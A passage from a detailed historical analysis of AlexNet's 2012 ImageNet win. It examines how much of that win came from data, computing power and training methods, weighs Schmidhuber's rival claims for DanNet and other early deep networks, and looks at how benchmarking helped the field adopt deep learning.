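| Random colour changes | More than 1 | Not given |
| Averaging ten patches in testing | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Any one middle layer | About 2 | Not given |

The four top-5 figures total 4.0 points. AlexNet beat the best published method by 8.7 points, so these refinements would account for less than half of its lead even if their effects added up, which they may not.

Krizhevsky and colleagues took the last row as evidence that depth matters, because they said each convolutional layer has no more than 1% of the weights. Layer 3 has about 1.5%, calculated from the filter sizes they reported, but this hardly weakens the argument. A better objection is that removing a middle layer also removes between a tenth and a fifth of the computation, and they did not test a shallower network with the same amount of computation.

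### The contest result

The 15.3% that won the contest was the average of seven networks, two of which had trained on far more data than the contest supplied:

| System | Top-5 error, 2012 contest |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| One network pretrained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
| The five networks and two pretrained ones, averaged | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, University of Tokyo | 26.2% |

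The results for single networks come from the validation images, because the organisers kept the test labels secret. The team found that the error was almost the same on the validation and test images.

The team pretrained a network to sort all 15 million ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories, then continued training it on the contest's 1,000. This pretraining used labels, unlike the unsupervised pretraining of 2006. The pretrained network scored 1.6 points better than the ordinary one, but it also had a sixth convolutional layer, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

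The team also submitted the five-network average, which used only the supplied images and appears separately in the official results. It is the fairest entry to compare with the runner-up, which also combined several classifiers. The average made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, and a single network made about 30% fewer. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated with 99.9% confidence that the five-network error lay between 16.0% and 16.8% and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

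All the other teams in the main task used hand-designed features, mostly Fisher vectors, and the best three had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The 27.1% came from Xerox, the 2011 winner, now working with the French institute INRIA. Xerox estimated that it had gained about two points from better training since 2011, yet its error was higher than the 25.8% it had won with that year. The task had probably become harder, since the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds.

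The 2010 images allow a cleaner comparison, because all three methods were tested on the same photographs:

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest, six models averaged | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Fisher vectors, two classifiers averaged (2011) | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet, one network | 37.5% | 17.0% |

On the 2010 test set, a single network made a third fewer errors than the best hand-designed system. The labels for that set were already public, so a sceptic could suspect the team of tuning the network to them. The 2012 contest kept its test labels secret, so such tuning cannot explain the team's lead there.

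A similar network with a sixth convolutional layer also outperformed earlier methods on a harder task, an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million photographs. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published method.

### The meeting in Florence

The organisers presented the results in October 2012 at a workshop in Florence, during the European Conference on Computer Vision. The programme (ImageNet, 2012) scheduled the Toronto team last, after the Oxford and Tokyo teams, followed by half an hour of discussion. Fei-Fei Li had planned to stay home in California with her baby, but flew over when she saw the scores. In her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, she recalls that most people in her field regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

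Krizhevsky spoke to a full room. Yann LeCun then stood up and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to the journalist Cade Metz. Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers were not convinced. Some wondered whether other groups could reproduce the result, and whether a network that could name the main object in a picture would also be good at finding objects.

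The contest had already partly tested object-finding in a second task, which required a program to name an object and draw a box around it. Using only the supplied images, the Toronto team had an error of 34.2%, against 50.0% for Oxford. Russakovsky and colleagues nevertheless judge that Toronto's method of placing the box was weaker. The Tokyo team used Fisher vectors to win a third task, telling breeds of dog apart, which Toronto did not enter.

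Sutskever says in the podcast interview that before 2012 neural networks were not the best method for "pretty much anything", and that it was rational to ignore them. He overlooks speech recognition and the traffic-sign contest, but his claim is fair for the large photograph collections that vision researchers cared about. He thinks debates about methods had gone on for so long because no benchmark was hard enough to settle them.

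### The contests of 2013 and 2014

Other groups reproduced the result in the next contest. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the three previous years combined, and most used deep convolutional networks. Nine teams, including a consultancy whose entry listed one person, had a lower error than Toronto's 16.4% without using outside data. Matthew Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won with an error of 11.7%. Zeiler averaged several large networks and also used dropout.

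Toronto's rivals of 2012 improved quickly too, some much faster than others:

| Team | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | 27.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| University of Tokyo | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.3% |

In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams that entered used convolutional networks. Google won with an error of 6.7%. Oxford came second with networks of up to 19 layers that used ReLUs, as AlexNet had.

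The change took a little longer in object detection, where a program has to find every object in a picture. A team from Amsterdam won the first ImageNet detection contest in 2013 with hand-designed colour features, and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. A year later, the leading detection systems also relied on convolutional networks.

Other groups had been able to start quickly because Krizhevsky had made cuda-convnet public. To try a convolutional network, they no longer had to write their own GPU program, a task that had put many researchers off before.

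### The company and the code

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed a company, DNNresearch, hoping that a large technology firm would buy it and hire them. Google bought it for $44 million within months of the contest, according to Understanding AI. Hinton worked at Google for the next decade while keeping his post in Toronto. Sutskever left after a few years to help found OpenAI.

The purchase also gave Google the rights to AlexNet's source code. The general program, cuda-convnet, was already public, but the exact 2012 version of AlexNet was not, and many of the copies circulating under its name were reconstructions from the paper. In 2020, Hsu asked Krizhevsky about releasing the original. Krizhevsky referred him to Hinton, who put him in touch with Google. The negotiations took five years. Google's team also helped the Computer History Museum work out which of the many versions to publish,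 and the museum released the code on 20 March 2025.

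## How much was due to data, computing power and training methods

AlexNet combined a large set of labelled images, fast GPUs and several new training methods, so its win alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed. Most earlier projects lacked at least one of the three, which makes some comparison possible.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Labelled examples | Hardware | Unsupervised pretraining | Result | Effect on the field |
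|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer training, 2006 | 60,000 digits | Ordinary processors | Yes | 1.2% error on MNIST | Revived research on deep networks |
| First GPU networks, 2004–2009 | From none to tens of thousands | GPUs | Some | Training up to about 100 times as fast | Few researchers followed |
| Digit record, 2010 | 60,000 digits and distorted copies | One GPU | No | 0.35% error on MNIST | The same group went on to build DanNet |
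| Speech, 2009–2012 | 24 to 5,870 hours of speech | Mostly GPUs | In most systems | 7% to 33% fewer errors | Microsoft and Google changed their products |
| ImageNet winners, 2010 and 2011 | 1.2 million photographs | Ordinary processors | No deep network | 28.2% and 25.8% top-5 error | The number of teams fell from 11 to four |
| DanNet, 2011–2012 | From 30 tissue images to 939,000 characters | GPUs | No | Won four contests | Changed brain-circuit mapping and Chinese character recognition |
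| AlexNet, 2012 | 1.2 million photographs | Two GPUs | No | 16.4% top-5 error with the supplied images, against 26.2% for the runner-up | Most entrants switched within a year |

The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 used as many labelled photographs as AlexNet but no deep network, and their error rates fell slowly. DanNet was trained on GPUs with supervised learning, but the only everyday photographs in its main tests were the 50,000 tiny ones in CIFAR-10. Its contest wins did not change how most vision researchers worked.

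Google's 2012 cat experiment had a lot of computing power, with 16,000 processor cores, but did most of its training without labels. After a final round of training with labels, its network identified 15.8% of images correctly among about 20,000 categories. A network similar to AlexNet, trained with labels throughout, identified 32.6% correctly among 10,184 categories. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

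This pattern suggests that recognising photographs required a deep network, many labelled examples and a lot of computing power, and that no two of them were enough. The seven cases cannot prove this, because they cover only some of the eight possible combinations of having or lacking each one. For example, nobody tried a large convolutional network on ImageNet with ordinary processors, although Google probably had enough of them.

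The cases also differ in their tasks, their programmers and the researchers who had to be convinced. AlexNet used dropout and DanNet did not, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data. All seven cases are famous because they succeeded. Failed attempts would be just as informative, but researchers seldom publish them.

Even the number of labelled examples depends on what counts as an example. Microsoft's 24 hours of voice searches, at 100 frames a second, contain 8.6 million labelled frames, about seven times the number of photographs in the ImageNet contest. Neighbouring frames are much alike, so each adds far less information than a separate photograph. But an older recogniser could label the frames automatically, so speech researchers already had plenty of labels when GPUs became practical. This may be one reason why speech recognition changed first.

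### Adding up AlexNet's measured gains

On the 2010 contest images, AlexNet's top-5 error was 8.7 percentage points below the best earlier result. According to the figures in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, response normalisation, the second graphics card and overlapping pooling together account for 2.7 of those points, leaving 6.0 points to other factors.

Both systems trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, so a difference in data cannot explain the 6.0-point gap, though a bigger network might. The large collection may still have mattered because the network could make better use of it. One test would be to train both systems on a tenth of the photographs and see whether the gap shrinks.

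Scale and method are also hard to separate. The second graphics card counts as a design feature, but it increased the network's scale by adding filters. Such a large network was usable because of dropout and random patches, which count as methods. The paper gives no top-5 figure for dropout, random patches or ReLUs.

Finally, the team measured each feature's effect by comparing the full network with a version without it. Removing two features at once might reduce performance by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A rerun of a much older experiment shows how large this difference can be.

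### The 1989 digit network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size.

Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The 1989 network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 82. The difference probably comes from his substitute digits and from details that the original paper left out. A computer 3,000 times as fast did not in itself make the network more accurate. Faster computers improve accuracy only if researchers use them to train larger networks, train for longer or try more designs.

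Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, keeping each change:

| Change | Passes through the training images | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax outputs, with a matching measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a later rule for updating the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

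The largest gain came from shifting the images, which needs no advanced theory. Replacing the old units with ReLUs made little difference on its own in such a small network.

The final version in this rerun took nearly four times as long to train, and in 1989 it would have needed almost 12 days. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) is therefore not quite right to cite the rerun as an improvement made without extra computing power or data.

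Karpathy also increased the training set to 50,000 digits, with the old methods and with the new ones. The numbers of misread digits were:

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Together, the two changes removed 58 errors. Changing the methods first removes 50, and then changing the data removes 8. Changing the data first removes 28, and then changing the methods removes 30. The methods' share is 86% or 52%, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct. One solution is to average the two, which credits the methods with removing 40 errors and the data with removing 18. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

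Even then, the split does not separate the effect of more data from that of more computing power. Training on the larger set with the 1989 methods took 100 passes, so the network processed about 30 times as many images, counting repeats, as it did with the smaller set.

Some methods also work only at a certain scale. Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer design that does well on very large datasets, but it could not match the convolutional network. Similarly, in language models, the transformer's advantage over LSTM networks grows with model size, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

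### Google's experiment on three machines

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated Google's task on different hardware. Andrew Ng worked on both projects. Google had used 1,000 machines. The new system could train a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four gaming graphics cards.

The main difficulty was getting the graphics cards to work together. A card could calculate the weight changes for one image in milliseconds, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network would have taken at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues therefore bought much faster network connections and gave each card its own region of the image, so the cards had to exchange data mainly along the borders between regions.

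Their network had 1.8 billion weights and trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube thumbnails. Its best unit distinguished faces from other images with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for Google's. The two teams prepared their images and trained their layers differently, so GPUs do not explain the higher score. The result does show that 12 gaming cards could replace a data centre's worth of ordinary processors. A university group could afford GPUs, though other hardware could also supply enough computing power in 2012.

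The team then used all 16 of its machines to train a network with 11.2 billion weights, which took about three days:

| Object | Random guessing | Best unit, 1.8 billion weights | Best unit, 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The larger network did worse on every object. More tuning improved its scores slightly, and testing single units may miss what a whole network has learned. The number of images also stayed the same, and the larger network might have benefited from more. But a sixfold increase in size brought no visible gain without labels or a better design. The Toronto team had found that AlexNet, which was trained with labels, kept improving as they made it larger and trained it for longer.

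### Progress on ImageNet after 2012

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tried to measure the contribution of methods by comparing how much arithmetic different networks needed to reach the same accuracy. They retrained later networks from public code, stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of their copy of AlexNet, and counted the operations.

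By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer training operations than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. The number of operations required had halved every 16 months, while hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. The figure of 44 counts all 90 of AlexNet's passes, but AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62, and stopping there would reduce the figure to 30.

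These results suggest that GPUs were necessary only with the methods of the time. A 44th of AlexNet's training time on two cards is about six hours on one card. If the card was 30 times as fast as an ordinary four-core processor, the processor could do the same work in roughly a week. This estimate is optimistic because newer designs often use a chip less efficiently, but better methods could have replaced a good deal of hardware.

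Hernandez and Brown could not apply their approach to AlexNet, the advance that made 2012 a turning point, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy. They suspect that progress is often fastest just before a system first achieves something new. They suggest that such advances might be worth a factor of 100 or more, but this is a guess.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published results for ImageNet networks:

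accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · log(computing power)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · log(training images)

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid, and AlexNet's computing power and number of training images each count as 1, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The terms with the year stand for better methods. The formula gives AlexNet an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or about 61%, close to the 62.5% it achieved on the 2010 images. To divide the improvement between any two networks, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values:

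| From | To | Methods | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | None |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same number of images, so data accounts for none of the improvement in the first row. Training methods mattered most in the early years, and computing power and data became more important later. These estimates are very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for the same performance about every nine months, but the true figure could be from four to 25 months.

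Their formula should not be used for the years before AlexNet, because it describes networks built after researchers had learned to use ImageNet. It predicts that AlexNet's accuracy would have fallen only from 61% to 59% if the network had trained on a tenth of the photographs. That is hard to believe, since AlexNet overfitted substantially even with all of them unless the team used dropout and random patches. The formula is therefore little help in estimating how much ImageNet contributed to the first success.

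### Three explanations

In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues named hardware as the main factor in their result. They had used a training procedure from the 1980s and handwritten digits collected in the 1990s, so the GPU was the newest part of their experiment. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave the credit to labelled data in their 2017 epilogue. CUDA was already four years old when they began work on ImageNet, while a large enough set of labelled photographs had become available more recently.

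Each group credited the last thing its own problem had been missing. Distorted copies gave the digit network a nearly endless supply of examples, but such copies could not replace millions of different photographs. The two claims therefore conflict less than they seem to. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results just from "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

Hsu gives equal weight to neural networks, big data sets and GPUs, and writes that "Each of these needed the other". In an interview that Understanding AI quotes, Fei-Fei Li similarly described AlexNet as the moment when the three came together. This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for why each ingredient failed on its own, and it does not require assigning each one a separate share of an improvement that depended on their combination.

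This explanation is also easy to apply after the fact. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes a 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich, who credited that decade's revival of neural networks to cheap memory, greater computing power and better learning rules. All three were real improvements, but interest faded again in the 1990s. A list of favourable conditions does not show how much of each is enough. Freundlich's list omits labelled data, which slightly favours the view that data was the missing factor.

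### Whether it could have happened earlier

A labelled collection the size of ImageNet could hardly have been built long before 2009. According to Understanding AI, collecting enough images would have been hugely expensive without image search engines and Mechanical Turk.

Computing power sets a similar limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. In 2005, the best graphics card that Steinkraus and colleagues tested trained a network with about 800,000 weights on about 300 images a second, or roughly a billion operations a second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 15 years.

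The GTX 280, which Raina and colleagues used in 2009, could do at most about a trillion operations a second. A program running at 30% of that speed, a common assumption in such estimates, would have finished in 18 days. Part of the difference came from faster chips and part from CUDA, which let programmers use much more of a chip's power.

By the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, a team with a few gaming cards could have trained a network like AlexNet, though it would have had to be smaller because the older cards had less memory. A smaller network could still have won, since the one-card version of AlexNet had an error only 1.2 points higher than the full version. At 18.2%, the one-card version would have beaten the 2010 winner by ten points.

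Dropout is a bigger obstacle, because Hinton's group did not publish it until July 2012. Without dropout and the two large layers that depended on it, their network that summer had a top-1 error of 48.6%, compared with 47.1% for the winner of the 2010 contest, which used hand-designed features. A team that entered a deep network in 2010 might therefore have done no better than its rivals, and sceptics would have taken that as confirmation of their doubts. Other remedies for overfitting might have worked in its place, however.

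The photographs and software needed for the breakthrough were not ready before 2009. The breakthrough could perhaps have come in 2010 or 2011 if someone had combined the available parts and found a way to control overfitting, but few people were in a position to try. Hinton recalls telling about a thousand machine learning researchers in 2009 to buy Nvidia cards, according to Understanding AI, but CUDA downloads peaked that year and then declined for three years.

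### The same question for recent models

Researchers now try to make a similar split for the large language models behind chatbots. Because these models soon outgrow any single benchmark, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, then compared the scores with the computing power used in training. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. The estimate depends heavily on the method, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a figure of 16 to 60 times. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the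 frontier*. This loss tracks how well a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan points out that it therefore leaves out progress in the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

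## Rival claims to the first breakthrough

People disagree about how much a result has to achieve to count as the first breakthrough, though hardly anyone disputes when these results appeared. Jürgen Schmidhuber names the 2010 digit record and DanNet, both produced by his group at IDSIA. The AlexNet team and most museum and press accounts date the breakthrough to 2012. Others point to the pretraining papers of 2006 or to speech recognition.

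### The case for 2010 and DanNet

In *Deep Learning*, an essay he last revised in February 2026, Schmidhuber (2019) divides the change into two steps. In 2010, when many researchers thought deep networks needed pretraining, Cireşan's plain networks set a record using backpropagation alone. In 2011 Cireşan's group switched to convolutional networks, and its network DanNet won four contests in a row before AlexNet won any.

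On this account, AlexNet followed an existing method of training deep convolutional networks on labeled data with GPUs. Schmidhuber accepts that ReLUs and dropout helped AlexNet but says that nobody needed them to win vision contests. In his view, the only important task left was to make known training methods run much faster on GPUs, and IDSIA had done that by February 2011.

DanNet's wins support him. On ImageNet, however, the Toronto group's July 2012 network needed dropout, and the large layers that dropout made usable, to beat the hand-designed system that won in 2010.

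Schmidhuber also disputes 2006 as the date of the first breakthrough, because he had already pretrained a stack of recurrent networks on unlabelled data in 1991. Each network learned to predict the next item in a sequence and sent only the items it failed to predict to the network above, which then had a shorter sequence to learn. He writes that by 1993 the method could solve tasks more than 1,000 steps deep.

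He also argues that the justification Hinton, Osindero and Teh gave in 2006 was essentially his own. He designed each level to shorten the description of the data below it, while they added layers to raise a lower bound on log p, where p is the probability of the data. These aims are nearly the same, because an item of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, so a more probable item has a shorter description. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he objects that the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton did not make this connection clear.

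This reply also weakens the case for Schmidhuber's own candidate, the 2010 record. If an early version of an idea outranks a later one that works better, that record loses to older work. Schmidhuber himself traces working deep networks to Ivakhnenko and Lapa in 1965, backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979. IDSIA's contribution was to make old methods fast and accurate, so its claim has to rest on practical effect, where AlexNet is a strong competitor.

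### The case for 2012

In the 2017 prologue and epilogue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that their network, AlexNet, "triggered an overdue paradigm shift in computer vision". They claim that vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two. They do not claim to have invented the method, and they give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks.

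The introduction to "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" contains an answer to the 2010 claim. It says that data sets of tens of thousands of images are enough to solve simple recognition tasks quite well. Its example is MNIST, where the best error rate was then below 0.3%, and it cites IDSIA's work for that figure. For the Toronto team, then, success on digits did not show that a network could recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

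Krizhevsky and colleagues write that AlexNet "almost halved" the error rate for recognizing objects in natural images, and Schmidhuber writes that DanNet more than halved it for object recognition in 2011. Both claims are defensible. AlexNet made about 42% fewer errors than the runner-up when classifying photographs into 1,000 categories, and DanNet made about two-thirds fewer than the next-best program when classifying traffic signs into 43.

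Later accounts mostly credit Toronto with the first breakthrough. Peddie (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, describes AlexNet's win as the moment when machine learning researchers understood that neural networks "had decisively won". *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls AlexNet the "widely acknowledged starting point" of deep learning's rise.

These accounts are less independent than their number suggests. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* supports its choice by citing the 2015 review, which Hinton co-wrote with two others. VentureBeat's *10 years on AI pioneers Hinton LeCun Li say deep learning revolution* marked the anniversary of 2012 by interviewing Hinton, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who all had a stake in the answer. Hsu thanks Hinton for reviewing the text of the museum's history. The accounts may still be right, but contest entries and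 publication counts are better evidence.

### The cases for 2006 and for speech

People who name 2006 as the first breakthrough can point out that the other candidates grew partly out of that year's work. The phrase "deep learning" came into common use around then, and Hinton's students came to speech and image recognition through pretraining. However, most of the later successes in vision did not use this kind of pretraining.

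Speech recognition has the best claim to have changed an industry first, since Microsoft and Google had deep networks in their products before AlexNet's win. Matthew Zeiler, who won the ImageNet contest in 2013, called the speech results promising but said they "didn't take off publicly as much" as the ImageNet win. Zeiler's point explains why the speech results are less famous, but it is a poor reason to rank them second.

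### Six meanings of "first"

The candidates come out in a different order depending on the test:

| Test | First to pass it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Training a deep network without pretraining | Convolutional networks, late 1980s; plain multilayer perceptrons, 2010 | Groups in Montreal and Toronto also trained deep networks without pretraining in 2010 |
| Holding a benchmark record | Convolutional networks on MNIST, by 2003; a plain deep network, 2010 | The 2010 margin was too small to rule out chance |
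| Winning a contest with secret test data | LSTM in handwriting, 2009; convolutional networks alone, May 2011 | Both came from Schmidhuber's group and its collaborators |
| Beating people in a contest | DanNet on traffic signs, August 2011 | Cropped images of single signs |
| Working at large scale | Speech, 2011; natural photographs, 2012 | DanNet's Chinese characters were also a large task, but contained no natural scenes |
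| Changing what most researchers did | Speech, around 2012; computer vision, from 2013 | DanNet had this effect in smaller fields |

Schmidhuber calls DanNet the first "pure" convolutional network to win vision contests. The claim would be false without the word "pure", because in 2009 a system that combined a convolutional network with support vector machines won three contests in spotting human actions in surveillance video.

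The claim to have been first to beat people also depends on which round of the traffic-sign contest counts. In the online round, IDSIA and its closest rival nearly tied, and both beat the organisers' figure of 1.19% for average human error. But entrants in that round could submit repeatedly and learn something about the test images from their scores. The final, which DanNet won clearly, is better evidence because it didn't allow this.

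### The "wake-up call"

Schmidhuber often supports the 2010 claim by quoting a reviewer of the digit paper, who called it a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". He repeats the quotation in his 2026 essay, in his post on DanNet, in SwissCognitive's *The 2010s our decade of deep learning outlook on the 2020s* (2020), in a 2021 interview with SwissCognitive and on the website Serious Science. All five accounts are his own, and he does not name the reviewer or quote the rest of the review, so they amount to a single piece of evidence from an interested party.

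The remark may well be genuine, in which case it shows that one specialist found the result important in 2010. It does not show that other researchers changed their methods in response. On Serious Science, Schmidhuber adds that "then everybody started doing this", but that was not true for the next two years. No team entered a deep network in the ImageNet contests of 2010 or 2011, and Google's speech researchers were still pretraining their networks in 2012.

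In 2014, Schmidhuber called convolutional networks with max-pooling, trained on GPUs, a commercially relevant breakthrough in efficient programming, one that had made a difference in several contests. He did not consider them a scientific breakthrough, because both the networks and GPU programs for them already existed. Critics could quote this as an admission about DanNet, but it fits his 2026 description of DanNet as a "practical breakthrough". By the same standard, AlexNet was not a scientific breakthrough either.

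Schmidhuber's emphasis changed after 2014. He now writes that DanNet set off a revolution. This is a claim about its influence on other people, and the evidence for that influence is much weaker than the evidence for its speed.

### Why one contest could convert a field

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli argue that AlexNet's success cannot explain its influence, since deep networks such as DanNet had won contests before. Any explanation must account for why researchers cared about this win and not the others. Their study is conceptual and draws on published papers and recollections, without a survey or count of its own.

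They compare the choice to one in the history of optics. Newton's early theory of light dealt with refraction and Huygens's with interference, so anyone who used an experiment on refraction to decide between them had already decided that refraction was the more important problem. Similarly, treating ImageNet as the deciding test meant accepting that sorting photographs on a huge scale was what mattered.

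In 2009 many researchers doubted the value of ImageNet. Jia Deng, who led the work on the data set, recalled critics asking why anyone would try thousands of objects when programs could not recognize even one well. By 2012 others disagreed with those critics. Ilya Sutskever said it was clear that doing really well on ImageNet would mean solving image recognition. Dotan and Milli think this hope of wider success made the 2012 ImageNet result persuasive. They cite a 2019 vision paper which pointed out that researchers had assumed, without systematic testing, that better ImageNet scores meant better results elsewhere.

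Dotan and Milli also argue, more controversially, that the win changed how methods were judged as well as which method led. Suppose program A is better when examples are scarce and program B is better when they are plentiful. Neither is better in general, so the winner depends on how much training data the benchmark provides. Deep networks resemble program B. According to Dotan and Milli, judging methods on large data sets with a lot of computing power therefore biases the comparison in favour of deep learning.

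This argument is too strong as an account of the 2012 contest. Nobody had designed ImageNet to suit neural networks, systems using hand-designed features had won the contest twice, and the losing teams had the same 1.2 million photographs as the winner. The argument fits the following years better, when researchers came to treat large data sets as the natural place to compare methods.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, look further back for the explanation, tracing the authority of contests to DARPA, the American military's research agency, which had paid for decades of AI research without a reliable way to tell whether it was working. They draw on archives, publication data and interviews with 45 people from universities, companies and government.

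In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed that speech recognition teams should compete for the best score on recordings they had not seen. In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams taking part, the statistical system won easily. Researchers had debated the two approaches for years, and comparing scores settled the argument. The practice, known as benchmarking, spread to computer vision and other fields, where researchers came to see small gains as routine progress and a large jump as a major discovery.

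This helps explain why the size of AlexNet's lead mattered so much. The 2010 record improved on earlier digit results by four or five images, which looked like routine progress. Koch and Peterson write that earlier networks had also used GPUs and large data sets, but that AlexNet was the first to beat other methods by a wide margin on a high-profile benchmark. Their history also fits the order of events, since benchmarking began in speech recognition and speech changed before vision.

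The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson makes the same point from experience in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He says there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that people broadly understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the episode "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise".

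Benchmarking also avoided reviewers' old objection that neural networks gave no insight, because a contest scores only accuracy. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, describes how benchmarking and neural networks then reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and it became harder to judge the networks by anything else because nobody could easily see how they worked.

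Koch and Peterson are less convincing when they write that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance. They call the ability to train on graphics cards AlexNet's key innovation, but DanNet had already been trained on them. Dropout is a better candidate for an intellectual advance.

### Dating the change from trends

Publication counts don't depend on anyone's memory. Koch and Peterson collected 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences, and searched their titles, abstracts and topics for keywords belonging to five approaches. They then used a statistical program to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed significantly. Papers on deep learning took off in 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

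The result supports 2012 as the turning point for vision and machine learning, but it cannot settle the wider dispute. The 14 conferences cover vision, language, machine learning and web search, and none is a main speech conference, so a switch in speech research in 2011 would hardly show. Papers also take months to write and review, so a jump in 2013 could partly reflect DanNet's appearance at the leading vision conference in the summer of 2012, a few months before AlexNet's win.

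Other sciences changed later still. *From inference to prediction* (2026) compared the growth of several statistical and machine learning methods with the growth of research as a whole. It found that since 2015, deep learning and AI had grown faster than total research output in all four broad domains it covered, while older methods such as linear and logistic regression had stagnated or fallen behind.

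Computing power gives an earlier date. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after deep learning arrived in the early 2010s. An earlier OpenAI analysis, which Dotan and Milli reproduce, put the break at 2012, with computation doubling every two years before then and about every three and a half months afterward.

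The IDSIA and Toronto networks fit the earlier date. Judging by its size and the number of digits it was trained on, IDSIA's 2010 record network needed between 6 × 10¹⁵ and 12 × 10¹⁵ operations. Two and a half years later, Toronto's AlexNet needed about 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 40 to 80 times as many. Over that period, doubling every 20 months would have given less than a threefold increase, and doubling every six months would have given a 32-fold increase. The actual increase was closer to the faster rate, though two networks are too few to establish a trend.

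A rise in computing power shows what researchers were spending, however, and a few groups with GPUs can bend the curve before anyone else changes course. The ImageNet contest gives a more direct measure of progress in vision. Using only results from the supplied training images, the best top-5 errors were:

| Year | Best error | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
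| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
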